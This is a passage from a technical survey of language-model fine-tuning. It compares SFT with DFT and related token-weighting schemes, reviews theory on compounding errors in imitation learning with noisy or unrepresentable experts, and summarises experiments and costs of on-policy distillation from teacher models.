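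| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

SFT sometimes made models worse. On olympiad problems, it lowered the smaller Qwen model's score from 15.88% to 12.63%, while DFT raised it to 27.08%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 62.2% to 54.9% with SFT and rose to 67.7% with DFT. DFT also beat SFT at each of four learning rates, so its lead doesn't come from one badly chosen learning rate.

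Other groups have found smaller gains from DFT, or none. Li, He and colleagues confirmed that DFT did much better than SFT in maths with Qwen3-4B-Base (34.66% against 20.00%), but SFT scored higher in programming (45.72% against 40.04%). In *Towards On-Policy SFT*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each method. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and its score on competition problems rose from 22.06% to 23.93% with SFT but fell to 17.09% with DFT.

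### Can the inverse weight explain poor generalisation?

Suppose the model gives a demonstration a probability of 1%. In the rewritten formula, the model samples it once in a hundred attempts, and that sample gets a weight of 100. On average, the low probability and the large weight cancel, leaving the weight of 1 that SFT gives every demonstration. Large weights add noise to algorithms that sample from the model, because a few rare samples dominate the average. SFT avoids this noise because it never draws those samples.

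The gradient with respect to a target token's score never exceeds 1 in size. Zhang and colleagues, and Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *GFT*, describe the gradient as exploding for unlikely tokens, but this is true only of the gradient with respect to the token's probability. For a token with probability $p = 0.01$, that gradient has size 100. Multiplying it by $p(1-p) = 0.0099$, the derivative of the probability with respect to the score, gives a gradient of size 0.99 on the score.

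The factor $1/P(y)$ also assumes that each prompt has only one correct response. If the demonstrator's responses vary, the demonstrator's probability of giving $y$ replaces the 1 in the numerator, as in the derivation in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025). A response that the demonstrator and the model both give 1% of the time then has a weight of 1, not 100.

The remaining part of the diagnosis is that SFT pushes hardest on unlikely tokens, whether or not they matter. This could well do harm, since demonstrations contain many arbitrary choices of wording and some mistakes. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by keeping the ordinary SFT loss but ignoring every token to which the model gave a probability below 20%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 22.67% with SFT on all tokens and 36.51% with the loss that maximises probability directly,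 which has the same gradient as DFT. Leaving out the unlikely tokens was enough to produce the whole gain, with a score of 38.16%.

DFT also makes a model less varied, which can raise its score without teaching it anything. Suppose demonstrators open with "Hello" 60% of the time and "Hi" 40%. A model that does the same gives the demonstrated word an average probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but one that always says "Hello" gives it 0.60. DFT therefore favours always saying "Hello" over the 60:40 split that SFT favours. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if each training step reaches its optimum, DFT eventually puts all the probability on the most common token in the data.

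This matters for the maths results because Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, which draws each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. One unlucky token can ruin a long solution, so a model that puts more probability on its most likely tokens will make fewer errors. Hu, Zhou and colleagues sampled more conservatively, at temperature 0.7 and only from the most likely tokens. In their evaluation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 33.72% before any fine-tuning, compared with 21.25% in Wu and colleagues' paper. SFT raised the score to 33.86% and DFT to 35.93%, so DFT's lead over SFT shrank from 13.5 points to 2.1. Hu, Zhou and colleagues also trained on a tenth as many examples and at a lower learning rate, so sampling may not explain the whole difference.

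DFT improved the average attempt but reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts. That share was 61.08% before fine-tuning, 57.54% after SFT and 49.81% after DFT.

In a supporting experiment, Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answer 100,000 questions four times each and trained it on its own correct answers. The model scored 23.97% with ordinary imitation, 35.43% with DFT on the same kind of data, and 32.00% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several fresh attempts at each question. Because the model had written all the training text itself, DFT's advantage over imitation here can't come from correcting for an outside author.

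### When the rare token is the lesson

DFT treats a low probability the same way whether the demonstration is odd or the model doesn't know something. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) explains DFT's effect by working out which probabilities each loss pulls the model towards. SFT pulls it towards 100% for the demonstrated token, while DFT pulls it towards a mixture of that target and the model's current prediction, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$. If "Canberra" starts at 1%, its DFT target is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01, or just under 2%.

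Wu and colleagues found this cost on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. Li, Qiu and colleagues then compared the two losses on tasks that varied in how familiar they were to the model. They measured familiarity by the average probability the model gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning.

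| Task and model | Average probability before training | SFT | Maximising probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medical questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 0.50 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Puzzles with letters drawn from symbols, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

The average takes little compute to calculate before training, so a developer can use it to choose a loss. It is a crude guide, though, because a model can be confidently wrong, and a familiar task may still depend on a few unfamiliar facts.

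### Choosing the weights differently

Several groups have kept token weighting but changed the weights. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) proposes giving the most weight to tokens the model predicts with middling confidence, and less to those it has mastered or finds very unlikely. Anchored SFT adds a penalty to DFT for moving away from the pretrained model. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026) describes this penalty as the forward KL from the pretrained model to the current one. In the tests by Hu, Zhou and colleagues, anchored SFT scored 36.49% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, barely above DFT, but it solved more problems within eight attempts (55.99%).

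DFT's weights come from the model being trained, so a token that becomes more likely also gets more weight. *PriFT* (2026) reports that this feedback moved models further from their starting point than SFT did, and takes the weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model instead. Under the same test conditions, it reached 38.68% and found a correct solution within eight attempts 59.80% of the time.

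The weights a frozen copy assigns can still be too low for a rare token that matters. Hu, Zhou and colleagues show the frozen copy the correct answer before it assigns the weights, while the model in training sees only the question. Suppose the frozen copy gives a step in the solution a probability of 1% without the answer and 30% with it. The step then gets a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.01. By Bayes' rule, this means that taking the step makes the correct answer 30 times as likely, in the frozen copy's estimate. The method scored 42.73%, and 64.69% within eight attempts, both higher than the original model's scores. It needs an answer or a useful hint for every problem, and the experiments covered only maths and code.

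### Baselines and groups of responses

The policy-gradient view also suggests subtracting a baseline from the reward. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) has the model attempt each question twice and multiplies the SFT loss on the demonstration by one minus the model's success rate. The loss gets full weight if the model fails both times, half weight if it succeeds once, and zero weight if it succeeds both times.

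In ordinary reinforcement learning, a baseline reduces noise without changing the average update, because the model generates the responses itself. Here the responses are demonstrations from another source, so the baseline changes what the model learns on average. The paper acknowledges that its update is a substitute for the policy gradient and not equal to it. In practice, the method does less to replace solutions that already work. After training on 10,000 maths questions, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 57.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 52.2% after SFT and 56.4% before training. Most of the improvement over SFT therefore came from avoiding the drop that SFT caused. GRPO reached 59.4%, but used eight attempts per question.

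This method gives the most weight to questions the model fails, whereas DFT gives the least weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Both start from the same interpretation of SFT as a policy gradient, so a developer can't decide which examples to emphasise from that interpretation alone.

Gan and colleagues reward eight responses to each question as a group: one demonstration, three solutions from a larger teacher and four attempts by the model. They subtract the group's average from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. If the demonstration and the teacher's solutions are correct and the model's attempts are wrong, the correct responses get +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the model's own mistakes less likely, which SFT can't do directly. To limit the effect of very unlikely tokens, the method applies DFT's weighting to tokens below a chosen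 probability and leaves the rest at full weight.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this group method scored 70.50% on a general maths test, compared with 60.66% for SFT, 64.35% for DFT and 65.97% for GRPO. The comparison with GRPO is the fairest, since both methods grade the model's own attempts. The gains didn't extend to DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, where SFT scored 46.51% on the same test and the group method scored 44.79%.

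### Moving the data towards the model

A developer can also keep the same loss and change the demonstrations. When Wu and colleagues replaced the NuminaMath solutions with checked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score after SFT rose from 18.01% to 29.16%, close to DFT's score on the original data. They also trained for three passes instead of one, which may have contributed to the gain. DFT on the new data reached 38.19%.

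But data that looks better isn't always better for a particular model. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) compares four sets of solutions to the same problems and finds that training on solutions with high reward scores can make small models worse at maths. The harm appeared with both SFT and DFT, so changing the loss didn't remove it.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make correct solutions resemble the model's own writing. When they showed the model an answer and asked it to write a solution in its usual style, the solution still contained some words that the model would rarely choose. Their method, Hinted Decoding, combines the model's predictions with and without the answer in view. When the prediction made with the answer strongly favors one token, it mostly determines the next token. When it doesn't, which often happens at points of style, the prediction made without the answer has more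 influence. The model then writes its final answer without the correct one in view, so faulty reasoning tends to produce a wrong answer, which a checker can discard.

They rewrote only the solutions to questions the model first got wrong, and kept its own correct attempts for the rest. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, initially scored 33.48% on competition problems. Training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions lowered this to 30.07% with SFT and 30.22% with DFT. SFT on the rewritten data raised it to 36.63%. Adding their own new weighting scheme to the rewritten data gave 36.21%, so for this model the data mattered far more than the loss. For the base model, which had not been post-trained, the same weighting raised the score from 25.54% to 27.37%.

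The rewritten set differed from the original in more than style, because it included the model's own successes and left out failed rewrites. It also took about 140 GPU hours, compared with 33 for SFT on the original solutions. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that their results surpassed DPO and similar methods that use stored data, but the conference abstract of *Towards On-Policy SFT* uses the more cautious "on par with".

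## Whether small errors compound when the model writes its own text

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to continue a demonstrator's text, but when the model generates, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it is the oldest argument for on-policy training. One wrong token could lead the model into unfamiliar text, where it would make more mistakes. Theoretical work since 2024 has shown that the damage depends on conditions that only some language models meet.

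### The classical argument

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, made the argument for imitation in general, which includes robots and self-driving cars as well as text. It has four premises:

1. The demonstrations show what the expert does only after prefixes that the expert reached.
2. After those prefixes, the learner makes a mistake at each step with some small probability $\varepsilon$.
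3. A mistake takes the learner to a prefix unlike any in the demonstrations.
4. The learner can't find its way back, so it gets every later step wrong too.

Suppose a response has $T$ steps. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and the learner then loses that step and all later ones, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up these losses:

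$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}\;\le\;\min\{T,\ \varepsilon T^2\}$$

The loss grows with the square of the length because a longer response has more steps where the first mistake can occur and more steps after it that can be lost. With an error rate of 0.1%, the learner loses an average of 4.9 steps in a response of 100 steps and 18.8 in a response of 200. In a response of 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, and the average loss is 368 steps, compared with 1 if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

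The loss can grow this way even if the learner sometimes recovers by luck. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from sequence prediction. The example's formula fits a string of bits in which each bit depends on the one before, so a mistake makes all later bits wrong until another mistake flips them back. At the same error rate, an average of 284 bits in 1,000 would be wrong.

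All these calculations take the error rate as given. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in the example Ross and Bagnell used to prove quadratic growth, ordinary imitation would learn the task perfectly from a single demonstration. The example shows how much a certain error rate would hurt performance, but not that a learner must have that error rate.

The argument also fits text less well than driving. A token that differs from the expert's may be just as good, like "Hi" for "Hello", and a writer can correct an earlier mistake by adding "wait, that's wrong". *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have still speculated that compounding errors are a fundamental limit of models that write one token at a time. The usual version of this claim is that a model with accuracy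 $p$ per step completes $t$ steps without error with probability $p^t$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states that this formula assumes constant accuracy, independent steps and no self-correction. Under the same formula, a small gain in accuracy lets a model complete many more steps. The number of steps it has an even chance of completing without error rises from about 69 at 99% accuracy to about 693 at 99.9%.

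### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which gives the learner training examples that start from its own mistakes. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The expert does the task several times, and the learner trains on these demonstrations.
2. The learner does the task itself, and the trainer records every state it reaches.
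3. The expert says what it would do next in each of those states.
4. The trainer adds these answers to the dataset and trains the learner on all the data collected so far.
5. The trainer repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the version that does best on a validation test.

Suppose a model works out 17 × 6 and writes "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 48". Expert demonstrations would probably never contain this prefix, so imitation alone gives the model no example of what to write next. Under DAgger, the expert sees the prefix and might continue with "wait, 7 × 6 is 42".

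Ross and colleagues proved that a learner with error rate $\varepsilon$ on the states it reaches itself loses at most $uT\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps compared with the expert. Here $u$ is the largest loss one wrong step can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If repairing any mistake takes the expert 5 steps, then $u = 5$, and at an error rate of 0.1% the learner loses at most 5 steps in 1,000. The older bound, $\varepsilon T^2$, allows a loss of all 1,000. But some mistakes are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and then $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the guarantee no better than the older bound.

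The two error rates are not directly comparable, because a DAgger learner has to do well on a wider range of states than a learner trained only on the expert's states. The number of rounds the guarantee requires also grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, and the expert has to label every step of every round. A person would have to supply the next token after every prefix of a flawed answer, which would be very tedious. A teacher model can do this quickly, which is why on-policy distillation is practical. DAgger also keeps the states that earlier versions of the learner reached, so some of its training data is off-policy by the provenance definition.

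### Why longer demonstrations need not mean worse imitation

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenged the idea that imitation from a fixed dataset has to get worse with length. ("Behaviour cloning" is the robotics term for plain imitation of demonstrations.) They considered a learner that picks the policy with the lowest log loss, the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, from a set $\Pi$ of candidates that includes the expert. If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

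$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the expert's average reward minus the learner's. On the right, $R$ is the largest total reward a response can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length $T$ does not appear. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations, a maximum reward of 1 and $\delta$ = 5%, the learner's average reward is at most 0.014 below the expert's for responses of any length.

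The proof uses the fact that a learner's *first* departure from the expert always follows a prefix that the expert would also have written, since the two have made the same choices until then. The expert's demonstrations therefore contain the information needed to estimate how often the learner departs at all. After departing, the learner can do as badly as in the classical argument, but the loss is at most $R$.

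This is consistent with the classical calculation, which fixes the error rate per step and makes the response longer. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations, and a longer demonstration contains more examples to learn from. Suppose the learner departs from the expert in 5% of responses. That is an error rate of about 0.05% per step in responses of 100 steps, but only about 0.005% in responses of 1,000 steps. Under the theorem's conditions, longer demonstrations can reduce the learner's error rate per step by this much.

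Language models easily meet two of these conditions. Developers already use the log loss, and a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns from one token can help with all the others. Without this sharing, the learner would have to learn each position separately, and $\ln|\Pi|$ would grow with sequence length. Rajaraman and colleagues studied a learner of this kind, which makes a separate choice for every state and time step. They proved that its worst-case loss is at least proportional to $|S|T^2/n$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, even if it can query the expert during training.

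They also found that with a deterministic expert, $T^2$ can fall to $T^{1.5}$ if the effect of each action on the state is known. This condition always holds for a model that only writes text, but almost every long prefix is a separate state, so $|S|$ is enormous and the bound gives no useful guarantee for text.

The task determines whether the maximum total reward $R$ grows with the length of the text. If a maths solution receives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, $R$ is 1 at any length. If every sentence of a report receives its own mark, $R$ and the bound both grow linearly with the number of sentences.

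The most doubtful condition is that the set of candidates contains the expert. A student with the same architecture as its teacher can in principle copy it exactly, but a much smaller student may not be able to. Imitating people is even harder, because they often know things that aren't in the prompt. A doctor who has examined a patient may write an answer that no model could derive from the patient's question alone.

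A more practical limitation is the size of $\Pi$. For simple models with $d$ parameters, Foster and colleagues replace $\ln|\Pi|$ with roughly $d$. If the same held for a language model with billions of parameters, the theorem would guarantee nothing with 10,000 demonstrations. Fine-tuning works far better than that, probably because the model has already learned most of what it needs during pretraining, which the theorem doesn't account for.

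### Experts who vary their answers

Many experts are not deterministic. A teacher model sampled at temperature 1 gives different answers to the same question, and so does a group of human annotators. For such experts, the main term in Foster and colleagues' bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

This term also depends on how much the expert's random choices affect the reward. If the expert randomly opens with "Hello" or "Hi" and the greeting doesn't affect the outcome, that choice adds nothing to the term. The sum of these effects can't exceed the variance of the expert's total reward, which is 0.09 for an expert that passes a test 90% of the time, regardless of how long its answers are. But if every step earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, even when the learner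 can query the expert during training.

Foster and colleagues proved that querying the expert doesn't always improve on their guarantees when policies share parameters, but it can help a great deal in some cases. In one of their examples, the expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern, and a simple second move can repair a bad first one. A learner that sees only demonstrations has to learn the complicated pattern, while one that queries the expert can learn the repair from a few exchanges.

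Their experiments mostly support the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, they varied the length from 50 to 500 steps and found that imitation did about equally well at every length, or slightly better at longer ones. They also trained a small transformer to close three kinds of brackets in the right order, then trained a new transformer with the same architecture on its output. In this case, the gap between expert and imitator grew with length. They attribute this to longer bracket strings needing a more complex expert, and the expert's weights did get larger with length. The explanation is plausible, but it limits what the theorem guarantees for language. Long proofs are likewise usually harder to write than short ones, so a model may need more demonstrations to learn them even if errors don't compound.

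### Experts who make mistakes

The theorem guarantees that the learner will do almost as well as whoever wrote the demonstrations. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, ask what happens if the demonstrations contain slips and the learner should do as well as the expert would *without* them. They describe the noisy expert as a mixture:

$$\pi_\eta(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\eta\,\nu(a\mid s)$$

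After each prefix $s$, the expert usually draws its next token $a$ from the clean policy $\pi^*$, but with probability $\eta$ it draws from a noise distribution $\nu$ instead. For responses of $T$ steps, a learner with only a fixed set of these demonstrations may need more of them by a factor of about $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$. With 1% noise, the factor is 2.8 for responses of 100 steps and about 23,600 for responses of 1,000 steps.

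The number is large because one slip can spoil the rest of a demonstration. At 1% noise, only about one demonstration in 23,000 has no slip in 1,000 steps. In the worst case, the text after a slip gives no information about how the clean expert would have continued, so the learner almost never trains on the end of a correct response.

If the learner writes the prefixes and queries the noisy expert after each one, an expert error corrupts only one label, because the next query starts from the learner's own text rather than the expert's mistake. For general experts, the number of exchanges needed then grows at most with $T^2$, which is much slower than exponential growth when responses are long. For a deterministic expert, the number need not grow with length at all, and 1% noise raises it by less than 5%.

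Most of these results assume that the learner knows both $\eta$ and $\nu$, which Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Without that knowledge, a learner that sees an expert write "Hi" 1% of the time may be unable to tell whether it is noise or deliberate variation. Sriraman and colleagues drop the assumption for deterministic experts, provided that the noise is limited and spread over enough tokens for the correct one to stand out.

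The exponential factor is also a worst case. A typo in a human answer rarely makes the rest of the answer useless, and people often notice and correct their mistakes. Demonstrations that include corrections could help the learner by showing it how to recover. When Sriraman and colleagues varied the length and the noise in their first experiment, plain imitation sometimes learned faster or better with a little noise than with clean data.

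### Two tests with noisy teachers

That experiment used small transformers that add 31 digits, each between 0 and 6, and keep only the remainder after division by 7. The model writes the running total after each digit. The teacher was almost perfect until the experimenters added noise, which replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time. After the first wrong total, all later ones were random. Only about 8,800 of the 3 million demonstrations in the training set, or 0.3%, were correct throughout.

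Plain imitation learned fastest from the clean teacher but learned nothing from the noisy one. Two versions of on-policy distillation also failed with the noisy teacher, although the student wrote the prefixes. They sampled each token the student added to the prefix, which sometimes produced a wrong total, and the teacher's feedback was random from then on. Two other versions always added the student's most likely token instead, and they reached perfect accuracy. The successful methods needed both the student's prefixes and a way to keep mistakes out of them. The noise was designed to be as destructive as the theory allows, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

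The other experiment used GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. The teacher was the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which solved 59.89% of the problems, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version, which solved 9.09%. The experiment sampled the teacher at temperature 1 for the "clean" condition and at temperature 4 for the "noisy" one. At temperature 4, the teacher often wrote random characters and solved none of the problems.

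With the clean teacher, every on-policy method did much better than plain imitation, and the best reached about 40%. With the noisy teacher, imitation and on-policy distillation with sampled prefixes both fell to 0%. The results are less clear for the versions that always used the student's most likely token. In the paper's main text, only the reverse KL version worked, but in an appendix, the forward KL version also rose above the student's original 9.09%.

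Some learning is possible here because a higher temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order. After a sensible prefix, the teacher may still give the right token the highest probability, even though the text it would generate on its own is nonsense. This noise differs from the noise in the theory, which occurs at a fixed rate and doesn't affect the expert's other choices. Noise may also not be the only reason that on-policy training did better, since the teacher was almost four times the student's size and on-policy training was already ahead with the clean teacher.

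### Students too small to represent the teacher

Rohatgi and colleagues studied the case where no available student can copy the teacher exactly. They measured the gap between two models by comparing their probabilities for whole responses. If the best available student has a gap of $g$ from the teacher, training with the log loss can produce a student whose gap is proportional to $gT$, where $T$ is the response length in tokens. A gap of 0.001 could then become large in responses of 1,000 tokens.

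This can happen because the log loss, like forward KL, heavily penalises a student for giving very low probability to something the teacher writes. Suppose the best small student matches the teacher on 999 responses out of 1,000 but can't write the last one. That response could add a large loss at every token, so its total loss grows with its length. Training may then produce a student that does better on this response and worse on the others.

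Changing the loss for each token can't remove the problem entirely. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that minimises a sum of per-step losses can have a gap at least proportional to $gT$, and the result extends to some methods that query the expert. But in the example that proves this for all such methods, $g$ is only $2^{-T}$, so the gap is tiny even after multiplication by $T$. The example rules out a better general guarantee, but it doesn't show that a real student would perform badly. The result for the ordinary log loss is more worrying because it also applies when $g$ is not tiny.

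A method that compares whole responses can avoid the dependence on length, and the demonstrations contain enough information for it, but it requires a lot of computation. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, for a simplified type of language model, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor $T$ to a constant, assuming a standard problem in cryptography is hard. For models with a vocabulary of two tokens, they found a way to divide the factor by any chosen constant, but the computation grows quickly as the constant increases.

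### Whether current models recover from mistakes

The premise that a learner can't recover from a mistake is easy to test by adding one to a trained model's text. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode turned off, a long series of records to process. Each answer had to include the number of records processed so far. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still off by 10 when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. When Serval put a reminder of the correct count before each later message, the model corrected itself within two steps in all 20 runs.

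The model still added 1 correctly each time, so the mistake persisted without making the model worse at the task. One slip would be enough to fail a test scored only on the final count, but would lose just one mark if each step were scored on adding 1. Other errors became more common over time. The rate at which the model made its first mistake in telling repeated records from new ones rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the next 200. Part of the increase came from harder questions, because only the later steps could contain repeats of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier.

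Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words appeared one at a time. Most models were almost perfect on the first word, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without reasoning, made an error within the first 15 words more than half the time. To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With a perfect history, accuracy was somewhat lower at the hundredth word than at the start, which suggests that length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, and larger models were just as prone to this effect.

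Models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. They could also do many more steps in a single response. GPT-5 did over 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best of the models tested in 2025, did 432. Reasoning lets a model recompute a total instead of continuing from the last one it wrote. Reasoning models are also trained differently, often with reinforcement learning on their own attempts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that training from that of the extra reasoning. To test whether imitation causes the failure to recover, an experimenter would have to train one copy of a model on demonstrations and another on its own attempts, then add the same mistakes to both copies' text.

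## Learning from a teacher model's outputs

Unlike a human demonstrator, a teacher model can provide the probability it assigns to every possible token at each position, both in its own answers and in text that the student wrote. How much this helps the student depends partly on how similar the two models are.

### Text or probabilities

Text-level distillation is supervised fine-tuning on responses generated by the teacher. Probability-level distillation, also known as logit distillation, trains the student to match the teacher's whole next-token distribution. Suppose that after some prefix the teacher gives "so" a probability of 70%, "thus" 20% and "but" 10%, and then generates "so". Text-level training moves the student's probability for "so" towards 100%, whereas probability-level training moves its probabilities for all three words towards the teacher's.

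Thinking Machines point out that, with enough samples, training on the teacher's text has the same target as training on its probabilities, because a teacher that gives "so" a probability of 70% also writes it 70% of the time. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the same bound on learning speed for both methods. But the proof applies to a learner that treats each prefix separately and sees it many times. A real dataset usually contains a long prefix only once, so the text shows one of the teacher's options for the next token, while the probabilities show them all.

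Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position takes a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a response of 10,000 tokens needs 1.5 billion probabilities, or 3 gigabytes at two bytes each. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that use less memory. A trainer can compare the teacher and student on only the few tokens that the student considers most likely, or on only the token that the student wrote. Both methods require the two models to divide text into the same tokens.

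Early results from imitating a teacher's text were discouraging. Thinking Machines cite *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) for the finding that a student can learn a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. This is plausible because every response demonstrates the style, but a particular fact may appear in only one response.

Developers later trained models on long worked reasoning, with much better results. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 reasoning problems with responses by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. The trained model scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. A DeepSeek model of the same size, distilled from a version of R1, reached 86%. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a confident style doesn't raise the score. These results don't show that imitation transfers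 factual knowledge equally well, because they only cover mathematics.

### Two choices in one objective

Most forms of distillation fit a single formula:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\mu$ is the source of the text. The term $D$ measures the difference between the two models' predictions after each prefix, and it can be the forward or reverse KL regardless of $\mu$. In *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write off-policy and on-policy distillation as the same objective, changing only the source of the prefixes.

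| Method | Who writes the prefixes | Usual KL direction | What the teacher supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | A person | Forward | Text |
| Off-policy distillation from text | Teacher | Forward | Text |
| Off-policy distillation from probabilities | Teacher | Forward | Probabilities along its own text |
| On-policy distillation | Current student | Reverse | Probabilities along the student's text |
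| Distillation on saved rollouts | Earlier student | Reverse | Probabilities along the student's old text |

In the first row, the person takes the place of the teacher. SFT can still be used because it needs only the text the person wrote, not the probability of each word, which is unknown.

The student and teacher can also both contribute to the prefixes. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B solve a problem and Qwen3-8B rewrite the solution more briefly, without adding ideas. They then trained the smaller model to match the larger one's probabilities on the rewritten text. The smaller model's responses became up to 27.1% shorter, and its accuracy improved on several benchmarks.

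The most common version of on-policy distillation works as follows. The student writes a response, and the teacher reads it in a single pass and reports how likely it would have been to write each token. The trainer then gives each token $y_t$ a score,

$$A_t=\ln\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

and changes the weights to make tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If the student wrote "Sydney" with a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 2%, the score is −3.4. A token that the teacher gives 90% and the student gave 30% scores +1.1. Averaged over what the student would write at that prefix, the score is the reverse KL with a minus sign.

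Thinking Machines show these scores for a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher strongly penalised the tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. In principle, a token's score should also reflect the bad tokens it leads to. Thinking Machines tried this and found no improvement, so they score each token only on its own.

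### Accuracy and cost in 2025

Thinking Machines started with a student model that scored 60% on AIME and compared ways of raising its score to 70%. Extrapolating from earlier progress, they estimated that imitation would need about 2 million prompts in total. On-policy distillation reached 70% in about 150 updates, using some 77,000 prompts. They calculated that it took one-ninth as many arithmetic operations as imitation if the teacher's responses already existed, and about one-thirtieth as many if they had to be generated.

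These ratios depend on a baseline that nobody ran. The two methods also used different teachers. QwQ-32B wrote the text that the student imitated, while Qwen3-8B scored the student's rollouts in the on-policy runs, although Thinking Machines counted the compute as if the scoring model had 32 billion parameters. The methods also differed in which model wrote the prefixes, the direction of the KL and the amount of information per token, so the compute saving can't be attributed to any one difference.

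The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has a cleaner comparison, but it is between reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. The Qwen team first trained an 8-billion-parameter student on teachers' text, then continued training from that checkpoint separately with each method, using only mathematics and programming problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
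|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' text only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better with a tenth of the computation. The hours in the table don't include training the teacher, which a developer without a suitable teacher would also have to do. No run trained for another 1,800 hours on the teachers' text, so we can't tell from the table whether the student should write the prefixes.

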